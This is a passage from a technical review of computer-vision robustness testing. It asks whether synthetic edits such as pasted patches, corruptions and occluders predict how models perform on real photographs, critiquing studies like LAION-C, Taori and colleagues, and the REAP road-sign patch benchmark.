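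Unedited photographs often show several objects but carry only one label. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, re-examined ObjectNet, a set of household photographs taken by crowd workers. Top-1 scoring accepts only the model's first answer, so it counts a model as wrong for naming another object in the picture. When Borji cropped the photographs to the labelled object, accuracy on bananas rose from 26.9% to 70.3%. Cropping also removes clutter and enlarges the object, so ambiguity explains only part of the gain. Borji also found many images that are hard even for people. A patch test on clear pictures of single objects contains little ambiguity about which object the label means.

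The classes can also change. The organisers of the competition behind the camera-trap dataset altered several class definitions between 2020 and 2021 and dropped the class "unknown". WILDS also leaves out some of this change, because Koh and colleagues removed test photographs of any species missing from the training data, even though a real camera trap may well photograph such a species.

### Successive frames

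Camera traps take a burst of photographs each time something sets them off, but WILDS scores every photograph separately. Koh and colleagues note that combining the predictions from a burst can improve the result. How much it helps depends on whether the errors occur together. Suppose a model misreads 10% of photographs and takes a majority vote over three. If the errors are independent, the vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the cause is a leaf stuck to the lens, the model misreads all three, and the vote is wrong 10% of the time. A patch test on single photographs gives 10% in both cases. Some traffic-sign systems also keep a sign in memory after it has left the picture, which can complicate the comparison further.

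Dependence between frames also reduces the amount of information in a test set. If r is the correlation between errors within a burst of k frames, n frames carry about as much information as n / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. For example, 1,000 frames in bursts of ten with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 180 independent frames. A tester who pastes patches onto video frames should therefore calculate the margin of error from the number of bursts or scenes.

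### Occlusion and dim light together

Changes that are mild separately can be severe together. Here are invented accuracies for a road-sign classifier, with all four measured on the same photographs:

| | Normal light | Dim light |
|---|---|---|
| No occluder | 95% | 90% |
| Occluder | 90% | 60% |

Someone who tested each change only separately would see accuracy fall from 95% to 90% each time and expect about 85% with both changes. Multiplying the proportions of accuracy retained after each change gives almost the same estimate, 95% × (90/95) × (90/95) = 85.3%. The actual error rate with both changes is 40%, well over twice the expected 15%.

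This could be because the model recognises a stop sign in two ways, by its lettering and by its red colour. It relies on the colour when the lettering is covered and on the lettering when the light is dim, so it can use neither when both changes occur together.

Studying the failures from the separate tests wouldn't uncover the problem. The model gets 10% of the photographs wrong under each change alone, so at most 20% fail in one test or the other. It gets 40% wrong when the changes are combined, so at least 20% of the photographs fail only under the combination.

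Testing all combinations soon becomes impractical as the number of factors grows. Ten factors, such as light, rain, distance, viewing angle and type of occluder, might each have five levels, one of which is "no change". Testing the factors one at a time takes 41 settings, and testing every pair adds 720. Testing every combination takes 5^10, or 9,765,625. With 1,000 photographs per setting and a computer that processes 1,000 images a second, the pairs take 12 minutes and the full set takes 113 days. Five more factors would extend that to more than 900 years.

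Testing pairs of factors is therefore practical, and a tester who suspects two particular factors needs to test only the four cells of the table. But pairs can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are combined, and many tests don't include pairs. Efe and Temizel's mixed test set, for example, applied at most one edit to each photograph, so no picture was both darker and smaller. Collecting real photographs doesn't solve the problem either, since any collection contains mostly common combinations.

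### Changes the model has already seen

The same edit can be a distribution shift for one model and not for another, depending on their training data. ImageNet-C, long the standard corruption test, adds noise, blur, simulated weather and digital damage such as JPEG compression to ImageNet photographs. Models trained only on the clean ImageNet photographs had no examples of this damage in their training data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that models trained on huge collections of web images did, because such images are often already blurred or compressed. A high score on ImageNet-C may then reflect training on similar damage more than a general ability to handle unexpected changes.

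The evidence in the LAION-C paper is reasonable but indirect. The researchers searched LAION-400M, a large web collection, and easily found images that resembled ImageNet-C's corruptions. They also measured how far each benchmark was from LAION using FID, a statistical distance computed from a network's internal features. It was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their new benchmark, LAION-C. They also cite models' worse performance on LAION-C, but an edit can be hard simply because it destroys information.

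LAION-C consists of distortions that Li and colleagues designed to be rare even on the web. They grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair, and chose 273 photographs for each. They then applied six distortions at five strengths, producing 131,040 images. They intended the strongest level to reduce either people or a mid-sized transformer to guessing.

They tested 58 models, as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both since superseded. For comparison, 19 people in a darkened room classified a total of 11,400 distorted images. Each image appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the viewer then had 2 seconds to choose a class. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five distortion strengths. EVA-G, a large transformer, is the highest-scoring model in the published results.

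| Distortion | What it does | EVA-G | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Rebuilds the image from small pictures of similar colour | 48.8% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws it as short line segments | 53.6% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitched | Displaces regions and colour channels | 70.8% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Lightens and darkens alternate squares | 97.2% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
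| Geometric shapes | Covers it with overlapping shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | Covers it with small pieces of other photographs | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| All six | | 67.5% | 55.2% | 47.0% |

GPT-4o scored 54.1% overall, Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, and a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet 19.9%. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best people on unfamiliar distortions. The overall figures support this, but the advantage comes entirely from the last three distortions. EVA-G did worse than the best person on each of the first three.

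Shapes and stickers are patch perturbations, so they leave the rest of the image unchanged. Stickers hide about 66% of the object at the weakest level and 92% at the strongest. Li and colleagues suspect that some models do well by using bits of background that remain visible. They also suggest that some models benefit from having been trained to fill in hidden parts of images. Neither explanation implies that a model would recognise a heavily covered object against a new background.

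Models and people also fail on different images. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency, κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance. A κ of 1 would mean that both observers err on exactly the same images. If a model and a person are each right 70% of the time, they would agree on 58% of images by chance, and if they actually agree on 75%, κ is 0.40. The measured values of κ reached only about 0.45.

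To see whether the distortions left enough information to classify the images, Li and colleagues trained a large transformer on other photographs with the same distortions. Its accuracy on the strongest vertical lines rose from 19.4% to 90.0%, so that distortion had left plenty of information. Under the strongest stickers it reached only 14.3%, not far above the 6.25% expected from guessing. The published scores for shapes and stickers are inconsistent. Before this extra training, the model's results at the five strengths average about 12% for shapes and 45% for stickers, but the overall table gives 64.4% and 24.6%.

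An unfamiliar distortion can change which model scores best. Across 40 models that did reasonably well on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so they order roughly one pair of models in six differently. A tester should therefore find out whether a model's training included edits like those in the test. Covering random squares is a common training technique, so a grey-square test may resemble what the model was trained on. This matters if the score is supposed to show how the model handles unfamiliar conditions, but less if the aim is to measure accuracy in rain, because the model will have to work in rain even if its training included plenty of it.

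### When a controlled edit is worth its omissions

Leaving the rest of the image unchanged is also the main strength of a simple edit. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) argue in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* that when a tester varies only one factor, any change in performance can be traced to that factor. Koh and colleagues likewise defend isolated synthetic shifts as useful for clean analysis, although they built WILDS because such shifts are not enough.

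A patch test compares the same photograph with and without an edit, so if the model reads a sign correctly before the edit and wrongly after it, the edit caused the error. Camera traps don't provide such pairs, so light, angle, background or the mix of species could each explain the 16-point drop, and separating them takes further experiments. A controlled edit helped to separate the causes for hospital slides. In earlier work that Koh and colleagues cite, researchers altered the stain colours in training images and closed the performance gap between hospitals on a similar dataset, which is good evidence that staining was the main cause.

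A patch test measures the effect of the edit itself, and the edit may differ from the hazard it represents, as when a model mistakes black squares for a crossword puzzle. Hofmeijer and colleagues similarly say that conclusions from synthetic tests depend on how faithful the simulation is. The size of the effect also depends on what the tester held fixed. In the invented example, the occluder lowers the score by 5 points in normal light and by 30 in dim light, so a test run only in normal light misses the larger loss.

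Knowing what caused an error matters more than realism when someone has to find a fault or confirm a repair. An engineer who retrains a detector to cope with covered digits can run the old and new versions on the same edited signs and see whether the change worked. With new road photographs, a difference in weather could hide an improvement or be mistaken for one. Simple edits also suit settings where other factors stay fixed, such as an inspection line with a fixed camera and constant lighting, where the main thing that varies may be a stray label on the product. They are a poor basis for approving a detector for a new city, because its errors there may come mostly from factors the test never varied, and the results won't show how many errors to expect.

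## Checking whether synthetic scores predict performance on real images

A tester can measure how well a synthetic score predicts performance on real photographs if there are enough models to compare and a labelled set of real images showing the condition of interest. Most published comparisons use whole-image edits, such as blur or simulated fog. Of the studies below, only one pasted patches over objects and compared the results with those for real occluders, and none included adversarial patches.

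### Running the comparison

The comparison needs three sets of images: ordinary photographs like the training data, edited copies of them, and real photographs taken under the condition that the edit imitates. Every model runs on all three. The sets must have the same classes, because choosing among 113 classes is easier than among 1,000. Taori and colleagues therefore compared results on ObjectNet, the set of household photographs, with results on ImageNet images from the 113 classes the two sets share. They also chose real sets whose labels people had checked, so that a perfect model could score as well on them as on ImageNet.

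Choosing real photographs that one model got wrong distorts the comparison. ImageNet-A, for example, contains web photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than a ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while for more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A real test set built from the current detector's failures would probably cause a similar distortion when comparing that detector with its replacement.

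A tester with scores on both synthetic and real images can check whether the error rates match, whether the models rank in the same order, and whether scores on each edit track scores on the real condition it imitates. The last check matters because good average agreement can hide one condition that the edits imitate badly.

The number of models limits how precisely a correlation can be estimated. With 14 models, an observed correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true value from about 0.47 to 0.93. With 100 models, the range shrinks to about 0.72 to 0.86. Several versions of one network provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated networks, since they tend to do well or badly together.

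### Separating robustness from standard accuracy

An accurate model tends to do well on every test set, edited or real. Two sets of scores can therefore correlate strongly even if the edit has nothing else in common with the real condition. Effective robustness removes this shared part:

ρ(f) = acc_shift(f) − β(acc_standard(f))

Here acc_standard(f) is the accuracy of model f on ordinary photographs, acc_shift(f) is its accuracy under the shift, and β(x) is the accuracy under the shift expected from an ordinary model with standard accuracy x.

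To find β, Taori and colleagues fitted a straight line to the two accuracies of their 78 standard models. They first converted each accuracy x to its logit, ln(x / (1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. This prevents the line from predicting an accuracy above 100%, as a line through raw percentages could. The line fitted closely, with an r² of 1.00 (after rounding) for ImageNetV2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet.

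Suppose that, according to the fitted line, a shift halves the odds of a correct answer. A standard accuracy of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which halve to 2 to 1, so β(80%) is 66.7%. At a standard accuracy of 90%, the odds fall from 9 to 4.5, so β(90%) is 81.8%. The hypothetical model that falls from 80% to 75% has an effective robustness of 75 − 66.7 = +8.3 points, and the one that falls from 90% to 76% has an effective robustness of 76 − 81.8 = −5.8 points.

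A training method can raise effective robustness (ρ) by lowering standard accuracy, so a high ρ doesn't make a model worth using. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the modified model's accuracy under shift minus the original model's. One of their tests counts a model as correct on a video frame only if it also gets the similar neighbouring frames right. On this test, ResNet-50 networks trained on adversarially altered images had an average effective robustness of +4.3 points and an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. Their accuracy fell less than expected when neighbouring frames were included, but an ordinary ResNet-50 was still the better choice because it was more accurate on the test than they were on average.

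With too few models to fit β, a partial correlation does a similar job:

r_sr·a = (r_sr − r_sa × r_ra) / √((1 − r_sa²)(1 − r_ra²))

The subscripts stand for the synthetic score (s), the real score (r) and standard accuracy (a). Suppose the synthetic and real scores correlate at 0.76, and each correlates with standard accuracy at 0.87. The partial correlation is then about 0.01, so the synthetic score adds almost nothing to standard accuracy as a predictor of the real score.

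### Transfer across 204 ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Besides the 78 standard models, the collection included 86 with some robustness measure, such as training on corrupted images, and 30 trained on much more data than usual. For the non-standard models, the researchers correlated effective robustness under synthetic changes with effective robustness on real images:

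| Real images | Image corruptions | Adversarial changes to the whole image |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| Frames from ImageNet's video collection | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Frames from YouTube videos | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Taori and colleagues conclude that synthetic robustness is at most weakly predictive of natural robustness. The two photograph collections support this, but the correlations for the video frames, 0.61 and 0.52, are moderate, and Taori and colleagues do not explain them. Video frames are often blurred and heavily compressed, so corruption tests may resemble them more than they resemble the photographs. This explanation fits one of their own results, in which training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images raised its accuracy on the YouTube frames by 6.3 points, with an effective robustness of 5.4. Similar gains were not consistent across the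 other real sets.

The corruption score in the table averages results over many types of damage, some of which predicted real performance better than others. Brightness changes and Gaussian blur were among the better predictors for new photographs, but models trained on brightened or blurred images did not gain much effective robustness on those photographs. The corruption score can therefore help identify the better model, even though improving the score does little for real accuracy. Training on the same edits that the test uses may raise the score and make it a worse predictor of real performance.

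### Choosing corruptions that track real shifts

A different set of corruptions might better predict performance on real images. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, looked for rules for choosing the set. They started with 40 corruptions and measured the overlap between each pair, meaning how much training on one also protects against the other. Suppose training on noise raises a network's relative accuracy on noisy images by 0.30, and training on blur raises it by 0.12. Blur training then provides 40% as much protection against noise as noise training does. If noise training provides 20% as much protection against blur as blur training does, the overlap score is the average of the two, 0.3.

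Laugros and colleagues used these scores to group the corruptions into six categories, including blurs, colour distortions, lighting changes and spatial transformations. They then measured how much the accuracy of 21 models dropped under each corruption. The average correlation between drops was 0.67 for two corruptions in the same category and 0.10 for two in different categories. A low score on one category is therefore almost useless for predicting scores on the others.

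They next built thousands of random benchmarks and correlated the drops on each with the drops on five real datasets. Benchmarks of six corruptions had an average correlation of 0.668 when the corruptions came from two categories, and 0.716 when one came from each of the six categories. With three from each category, 18 in all, the average was 0.748, compared with 0.702 for the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C. Balanced sets of only 12 corruptions reached 0.740, so size alone doesn't explain the advantage over ImageNet-C. With 21 models, a gain of 0.05 is small, and on ImageNetV2 the balanced sets did worse than ImageNet-C, at 0.785 compared with 0.857. Spreading the edits over distinct kinds of damage is still easy and sensible.

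The 0.857 looks hard to reconcile with the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found for a similar pair of tests. A likely reason is that Laugros and colleagues used raw accuracy drops. They acknowledge that drops are comparable only between models with similar standard accuracy, and say that their models meet this condition. That is doubtful, because the 21 models include a small ResNet-18, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and a large network pretrained on Instagram photographs. For similar models, *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) reports error rates on clean photographs of 17.8% with Instagram pretraining and 46.2% with adversarial training. Differences that large would raise the correlation regardless of what the edits measured. The two studies also used different sets of models, so the lack of a control for standard accuracy may not explain the whole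 gap.

### Comparing synthetic blur with real blur

Hendrycks and colleagues objected to an earlier version of the claim that synthetic robustness doesn't transfer. To test the claim, they collected 1,000 photographs from Flickr by searching for the names of 100 ImageNet classes together with the word "blurry". They then compared ten models' error rates on these photographs and on four kinds of synthetic blur. Six of the ten models are shown here. AugMix trains a network on random mixtures of simple edits, and DeepAugment trains it on images distorted by passing them through a deliberately damaged network.

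| Model | Error on clean images | Error on synthetic blur | Error on real blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
| + pretraining on 10 times more data | 22.4% | 59% | 54.8% |
| + AugMix | 22.5% | 54% | 54.4% |
| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 45% | 51.7% |
| + adversarial training | 46.2% | 74% | 71.6% |
| ResNet-152, a larger model | 21.7% | 58% | 54.3% |

The ten models rank in nearly the same order on synthetic and real blur, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Standard accuracy can't explain the best result. The network trained with both augmentations had a slightly higher error rate on clean images than the plain ResNet-50, but its error rate on real blur was 7 points lower.

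The two augmentations together cut the error rate by 20 points on synthetic blur, but by only about a third as much on real photographs. AugMix alone beat the larger network by 4 points on synthetic blur and tied with it on real blur. Neither augmentation used the exact corruptions in the test, but training on edited images seems to have helped more with edited images than with real ones. With 1,000 photographs, each error rate has a margin of error of about 3 points, which is too wide to distinguish between the models near 54%.

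Hendrycks and colleagues call their results on blur and on artistic renditions a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. That seems fair for the ranking of models under blur, but their other datasets show how limited the transfer is. They trained networks to recognise types of business from street photographs of shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico. Photographs from an older camera raised the error rate only from 27.2% to 28.6%, but French shopfronts raised it to 56.7%. DeepAugment did better than AugMix on ImageNet-C, yet on the French shopfronts it increased the error rate to 59.1%, while AugMix reduced it slightly to 55.4%.

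A dataset of clothing photographs is more relevant to patch tests. A ResNet-50 trained on moderately occluded clothes scored 77.6 in mean average precision on similar photographs and 41.2 on heavily occluded ones. Training with random rectangles deleted from the images, much as a grey-square test covers part of an image, raised the score by 1.4 points on the heavily occluded photographs and 1.3 on the moderately occluded ones. The network therefore improved at recognising clothes in general, but hardly improved at handling occlusion.

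These results are compatible with the weak correlations that Taori and colleagues found, because ImageNetV2 has no particular connection with blur. Taori and colleagues also found that DeepAugment with AugMix gave 11.2 points of effective robustness on the artistic renditions. An edit is more likely to predict real performance when it damages the image in the same way as the real condition.

### Driving scenes in bad weather

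*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) made this comparison for semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes photographed in ordinary weather in Germany and neighbouring countries. For the synthetic score, the researchers applied 15 corruptions at medium severity to Cityscapes photographs. The real images came from ACDC, a collection of photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

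They scored the models by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, this divides the area where the prediction and the correct labels overlap by the area that either of them covers, and then averages over the classes. These are the correlations across models:

| Synthetic images | Real images | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 corruptions, averaged | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
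| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The correlation of 0.759 in the first row means that the synthetic average accounts for about 58% of the variation in real scores between models. The other 42% could easily change which of two similar models is the better choice, and the correlation doesn't measure error rates. The data therefore don't support the conclusion Agnihotri and colleagues draw from this row, that researchers no longer need to photograph bad conditions. The paper itself limits the conclusion in one place to "relative analysis".

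The study does not control for standard accuracy either. It correlates raw scores from models ranging from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023). If each set of scores had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy on ordinary Cityscapes photographs, the two sets would correlate at about 0.76 even if the corruptions captured nothing specific to bad weather. The published correlations don't show whether standard accuracy explains the result. A partial correlation would have shown this, and the researchers either had the clean-image scores it required or could easily have obtained them.

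The results for individual conditions are clearer evidence against the claim. The correlations for fog and night were only 0.349 and 0.270, even though good models tend to do well on everything, which raises raw correlations. The standard code for the brightness corruption makes images lighter, so it was a strange choice to represent darkness. None of the 15 corruptions imitates rain. A corruption's name is also a poor guide to what it predicts. Frost, which overlays a picture of ice crystals, tracked real fog better than synthetic fog did.

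The published list contains 26 combinations of model and backbone trained on Cityscapes. If each counts as one data point, the plausible range for the correlation is about 0.72 to 0.94 for snow, −0.04 to 0.65 for fog and −0.13 to 0.60 for night. Synthetic snow therefore seems useful for predicting how models rank in real snow, subject to the earlier reservation about standard accuracy. But the researchers had to test the models on real photographs of snow and fog to learn that synthetic snow predicts the ranking and synthetic fog doesn't.

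### Pasted occluders and real ones

In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) ran the comparison closest to a patch test. They cropped animals, people and other objects from video frames with real occlusion, and sorted the crops into 23 classes and three levels of occlusion: none, up to half the object hidden, and more than half hidden. For the synthetic versions, they covered parts of the unoccluded objects with boxes (white, black, random noise or zebra-stripe texture) or with objects cut out of other photographs.

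Kassaw and colleagues trained 14 models on unoccluded images only, then ranked them under each of six occluder types, one real and five synthetic. To test whether the rankings agreed, they used the Friedman test, whose statistic Q grows as the rankings become more alike. Q was 71.0 at the lower level of occlusion and 65.5 at the higher one, far above the 22.4 needed for significance at the 5% level. They conclude that synthetic occluders are a reasonable substitute for real ones for comparing models.

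Q is easier to interpret when converted to Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. With six rankings of 14 models, W = Q / (6 × 13), so the two Q values give W = 0.91 and 0.84.

Those values are high, but five of the six rankings are synthetic, so agreement among those five can make Q high even when the real ranking differs. If all five synthetic rankings were identical and the real one were unrelated to them, Q would still be about 56. If the real ranking were the exact reverse of the other five, Q would be about 35, and the agreement would still be statistically significant. The Friedman test therefore can't show whether the synthetic rankings match the real one, which is what Kassaw and colleagues wanted to know.

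Their appendix lists all the rankings, which allows a direct comparison. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between the ranking under real occlusion and each of the others:

| Ranking compared with real occlusion | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|
| White boxes | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Black boxes | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Noise boxes | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Cut-out objects | 0.81 | 0.81 |
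| Zebra-stripe boxes | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| No occluder at all | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The synthetic rankings resemble the real one, so a weaker form of the conclusion holds. At the lower level, their average correlation with the real ranking is 0.83, compared with 0.93 between pairs of synthetic rankings. Cut-out objects look more realistic than plain boxes but predicted the real ranking less well.

The last row weakens the case for ranking models with the synthetic tests. With up to half the object hidden, accuracy on unoccluded images predicted the models' ranking on real occlusions better than any pasted occluder did. The partial correlation between the real ranking and the ranking under white or black boxes, controlling for unoccluded accuracy, is close to zero. With more than half hidden, it is about 0.7 for both colors, so plain boxes may add information when occlusion is severe. That estimate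 is based on 14 models, several of which are the same network with different training.

Much of the overall agreement between synthetic and real scores comes from a gap between two groups of models. Six models, all versions of the transformers Swin and DeiT, beat the other eight under every real and synthetic occluder except the zebra stripes. Among those six, cut-out objects at the higher level almost reversed the ranking under real occlusion, with a rank correlation of −0.73. Some of this reversal is probably chance, because the six scored within 3 points of one another under real occlusion, but someone choosing between good models faces differences of that size.

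Synthetic occluders can exaggerate a model's weakness to real occlusion, as happened with ViT, an early vision transformer. Its accuracy was 80.0% on unoccluded images and 65.9% when real occlusion hid up to half the object, which ranked it eighth. With each of the five synthetic occluders, it had the lowest accuracy of all the models, between 36.3% and 42.9%. Kassaw and colleagues don't explain the drop. DeiT has nearly the same architecture and stayed above 84% with four of the five, so ViT's training or the test set-up is a more likely cause than its architecture.

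For most of the other models, the synthetic occluders did less damage than real ones. Swin trained with Mixup, a method that blends pairs of training images, was the best model under real occlusion. It lost 13 points when real objects hid up to half of the target but only 1 to 3 points under the synthetic occluders. Part of the difference may come from the photographs, because the synthetic tests edited the clear images while the real occlusions came from other crops, which may also be more crowded or blurred. A detector trying to find a road sign behind branches would face the same mixture, so the loss is relevant even if occlusion doesn't cause all of it.

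### Models trained on web images

Most of the evidence above comes from models trained on ImageNet or another fairly small, well-described collection. Many newer models train on hundreds of millions of web images, which changes both their synthetic scores and their performance on real images.

Taori and colleagues found in 2020 that only more training data helped on several natural shifts, and that its effect was small and uneven. A network that used 300 million extra images dropped 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6. Another network trained on the same images had an effective robustness of −0.23. Cutting the ImageNet training set to as little as one thirty-second of its size lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. The variety of the images may therefore matter more than their number, although the experiment covered only sets smaller than ImageNet.

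Pretraining on web photographs can also reverse a ranking based on synthetic scores. Hendrycks and colleagues compared two versions of a large network, one pretrained on a billion Instagram photographs and the other trained with the augmentation methods DeepAugment and AugMix. The augmented version did better on the synthetic corruptions in ImageNet-C, with an error score of 44.5 against 51.7 (the older network AlexNet scores 100). But on their set of paintings, toys and other renditions, the Instagram version did better, with an error rate of 24.2% against 47.9%.

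The Instagram result may not show robustness to an unfamiliar condition. ImageNet's collectors excluded drawings and paintings, but Instagram has many of them, so the renditions may have been little shift for the model trained on Instagram images. Blur and compression may likewise be little shift for models trained on web images.

Effective robustness is harder to interpret for web-trained models because β describes models trained on ImageNet, whose training data closely resembles the ImageNet test set. If β is the earlier line that halves the odds, a web-trained model with 76% accuracy on ImageNet and 70% under the shift has an expected accuracy under the shift of 61.3%, so its effective robustness is +8.7 points. If further training on ImageNet raises its standard accuracy to 85% but leaves its accuracy under the shift at 70%, the expected accuracy rises to 73.9% and effective robustness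 falls to −3.9 points. For web-trained models, it is safer to report both accuracies alongside ρ and to fit β only to models with similar training data.

The 2025 driving study doesn't show whether synthetic scores predict performance on real images better or worse for web-trained models, because every model in it learned the task from Cityscapes. Someone testing web-trained models can't assume that the older correlations still apply and should repeat the comparison on a few of them.

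### Which use each study supports

The studies cover different tasks, models and shifts, so their correlations don't measure the same thing, and a higher correlation in one study doesn't refute a lower one in another. The studies can still be grouped by how someone could use the synthetic score.

| Study | Predicting the real error rate | Ranking models | Finding a weakness or checking a repair |
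|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | No support | Little beyond standard accuracy for new photographs, some for video frames | Weak support, since most repairs for synthetic damage did not help on real images |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No, gains on real blur were about a third as large | Yes for blur, no for new countries | Yes for blur |
| Laugros and colleagues | Not tested | Moderate support, without a control for standard accuracy | Not tested, but separate categories of damage need separate tests |
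| Agnihotri and colleagues | Not tested | Rough support on average and for snow, little for fog or night | Not tested directly |
| Kassaw and colleagues | No, synthetic occluders usually understated the loss | Rough support, but clean accuracy did about as well | Mixed, with one clear false alarm |

None of the five justifies estimating a real error rate from a synthetic score. A tester could in principle fit a conversion from one to the other, as Taori and colleagues did between two sets of real photographs, but fitting it would require real images of the condition, and it would hold only for similar models.

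The evidence best supports using synthetic scores to rank models, though accuracy on ordinary photographs often gives much the same ranking without an extra test. A patch test is worth using in model selection if it improves on that ranking. Checking this requires real photographs, but not necessarily many. The 1,000 blurry pictures were enough to show that a 20-point gain on synthetic images shrank to about 7 points on real ones.

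## Making synthetic edits more realistic and checking them against photographs

A real sticker on a road sign looks darker at dusk and narrower from the side, but a digital overlay often keeps the same brightness and shape in every photograph. Some newer edits copy these changes, and a few research groups have photographed real patches to check the results. They can compare how the edited and photographed patches look, or how often a model fails on each. Only the second comparison tests whether robustness scores from edited images hold for real patches, since a difference that people barely notice may strongly affect a model's output.

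### Fitting a patch to a real sign

In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark for adversarial patches on road signs. It covers 14,651 signs in 8,433 street photographs from Mapillary Vistas, a worldwide collection. Software adds the patches to the photographed signs, using settings the researchers stored for each sign so that any patch can be drawn at the right angle and brightness.

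The angle comes from the sign's outline, which the dataset provides. Labelling mistakes or objects in front of the sign can leave dents in the outline, so software fills them and then fits an ellipse or a polygon to it. The software then picks four reference points, such as the corners of a rectangle or the ends of an ellipse's two axes. The researchers checked all the annotations by hand and corrected the wrong ones.

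Matching the four points to the same points on a flat drawing of the sign gives a perspective transform. It moves a point (x, y) on the drawing to a point (u, v) in the photograph:

u = (ax + by + c) / (gx + hy + 1)

v = (dx + ey + f) / (gx + hy + 1)

The transform has eight unknowns, a to h, and each matched point gives two equations, so four points are just enough. The division makes the far side of a tilted sign smaller than the near side. A triangular sign has only three corners, so Hingun and colleagues use a simpler transform, with g and h equal to zero. The patch then slants with the sign but doesn't shrink towards the far edge.

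The brightness adjustment is also simple:

P' = αP + β

P is a pixel value in the patch, from 0 for black to 1 for white. β is the 20th percentile of the pixel values on the real sign, and α is the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles. Suppose that on a stop sign at dusk, the 80th percentile is 0.40 and the 20th is 0.10. Then α is 0.30 and β is 0.10, so white in the patch becomes 0.40, black becomes 0.10, and the pattern keeps 30% of its original contrast.

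The adjustment uses the same two numbers for the whole sign, so it can't put half the patch in shadow. It also changes red, green and blue equally, so it can't imitate orange street lighting.

The software then combines the transformed patch with the photograph, using the transformed mask in the usual edit formula. The transform leaves fractional mask values along the edge, which blend the patch into the sign.

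REAP gives patch sizes in inches and assumes a standard size for each type of sign. A 10 by 10 inch patch covers about 9% of a 36-inch stop sign. Real stop signs can also measure 24 or 48 inches, and the same patch would cover 21% of the smaller sign or 5% of the larger one. The dataset doesn't record which size is in each photograph, so some patches are too large or too small for their signs.

### Attack success on drawn and photographed signs

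Hingun and colleagues compared REAP with the sort of simple test that earlier work often used. They took one drawing of each type of sign, rotated it by up to 15 degrees and pasted it at a random position in a street photograph. They ran this comparison on REAP-S, a version of the benchmark that groups the signs into 11 classes by shape and size. (REAP-S was the original benchmark, and a 2023 revision added the main version with 100 classes.)

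An attack counted as successful if the detector had found the sign without the patch but missed or misclassified it with the patch. The table gives success rates for a small patch, 10 by 10 inches, and a large one made of two 10 by 20 inch rectangles. DINO is a transformer-based detector, and "adversarially trained" detectors are those whose training included images with adversarial patches.

| Detector | Small patch, drawn signs | Small patch, REAP-S | Large patch, drawn signs | Large patch, REAP-S |
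|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 43.9% | 5.1% | 98.8% | 53.6% |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 73.4% | 12.7% | 98.9% | 64.3% |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 22.6% | 0.1% | 52.7% | 4.3% |

The simple test gave a higher success rate in every row and distorted some of the differences between detectors. With the small patch, YOLOF looked 15.5 points worse than Faster R-CNN on drawn signs, but the two were level on REAP-S. Adversarially trained YOLOF seemed no safer than an ordinary Faster R-CNN on drawn signs, but on REAP-S the patch succeeded only a third as often against the trained YOLOF as against Faster R-CNN.

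Hingun and colleagues conclude that success on the simple test doesn't predict success on the realistic one. Their main evidence is that the sign types easiest to attack in one test were often not the easiest in the other. The simple test was somewhat better at predicting how detectors would rank. Across the six detectors in the table, the rank correlation between the two tests is 0.71 for the small patch and 0.66 for the large one, though six detectors are too few to make either figure reliable.

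Realistic patch rendering explains only part of the gap between the tests. The simple test also replaces the real sign with a clean drawing, and the researchers optimised its patches on that drawing. For REAP-S they optimised the patches on real signs, which vary much more and are therefore harder to fit a patch to.

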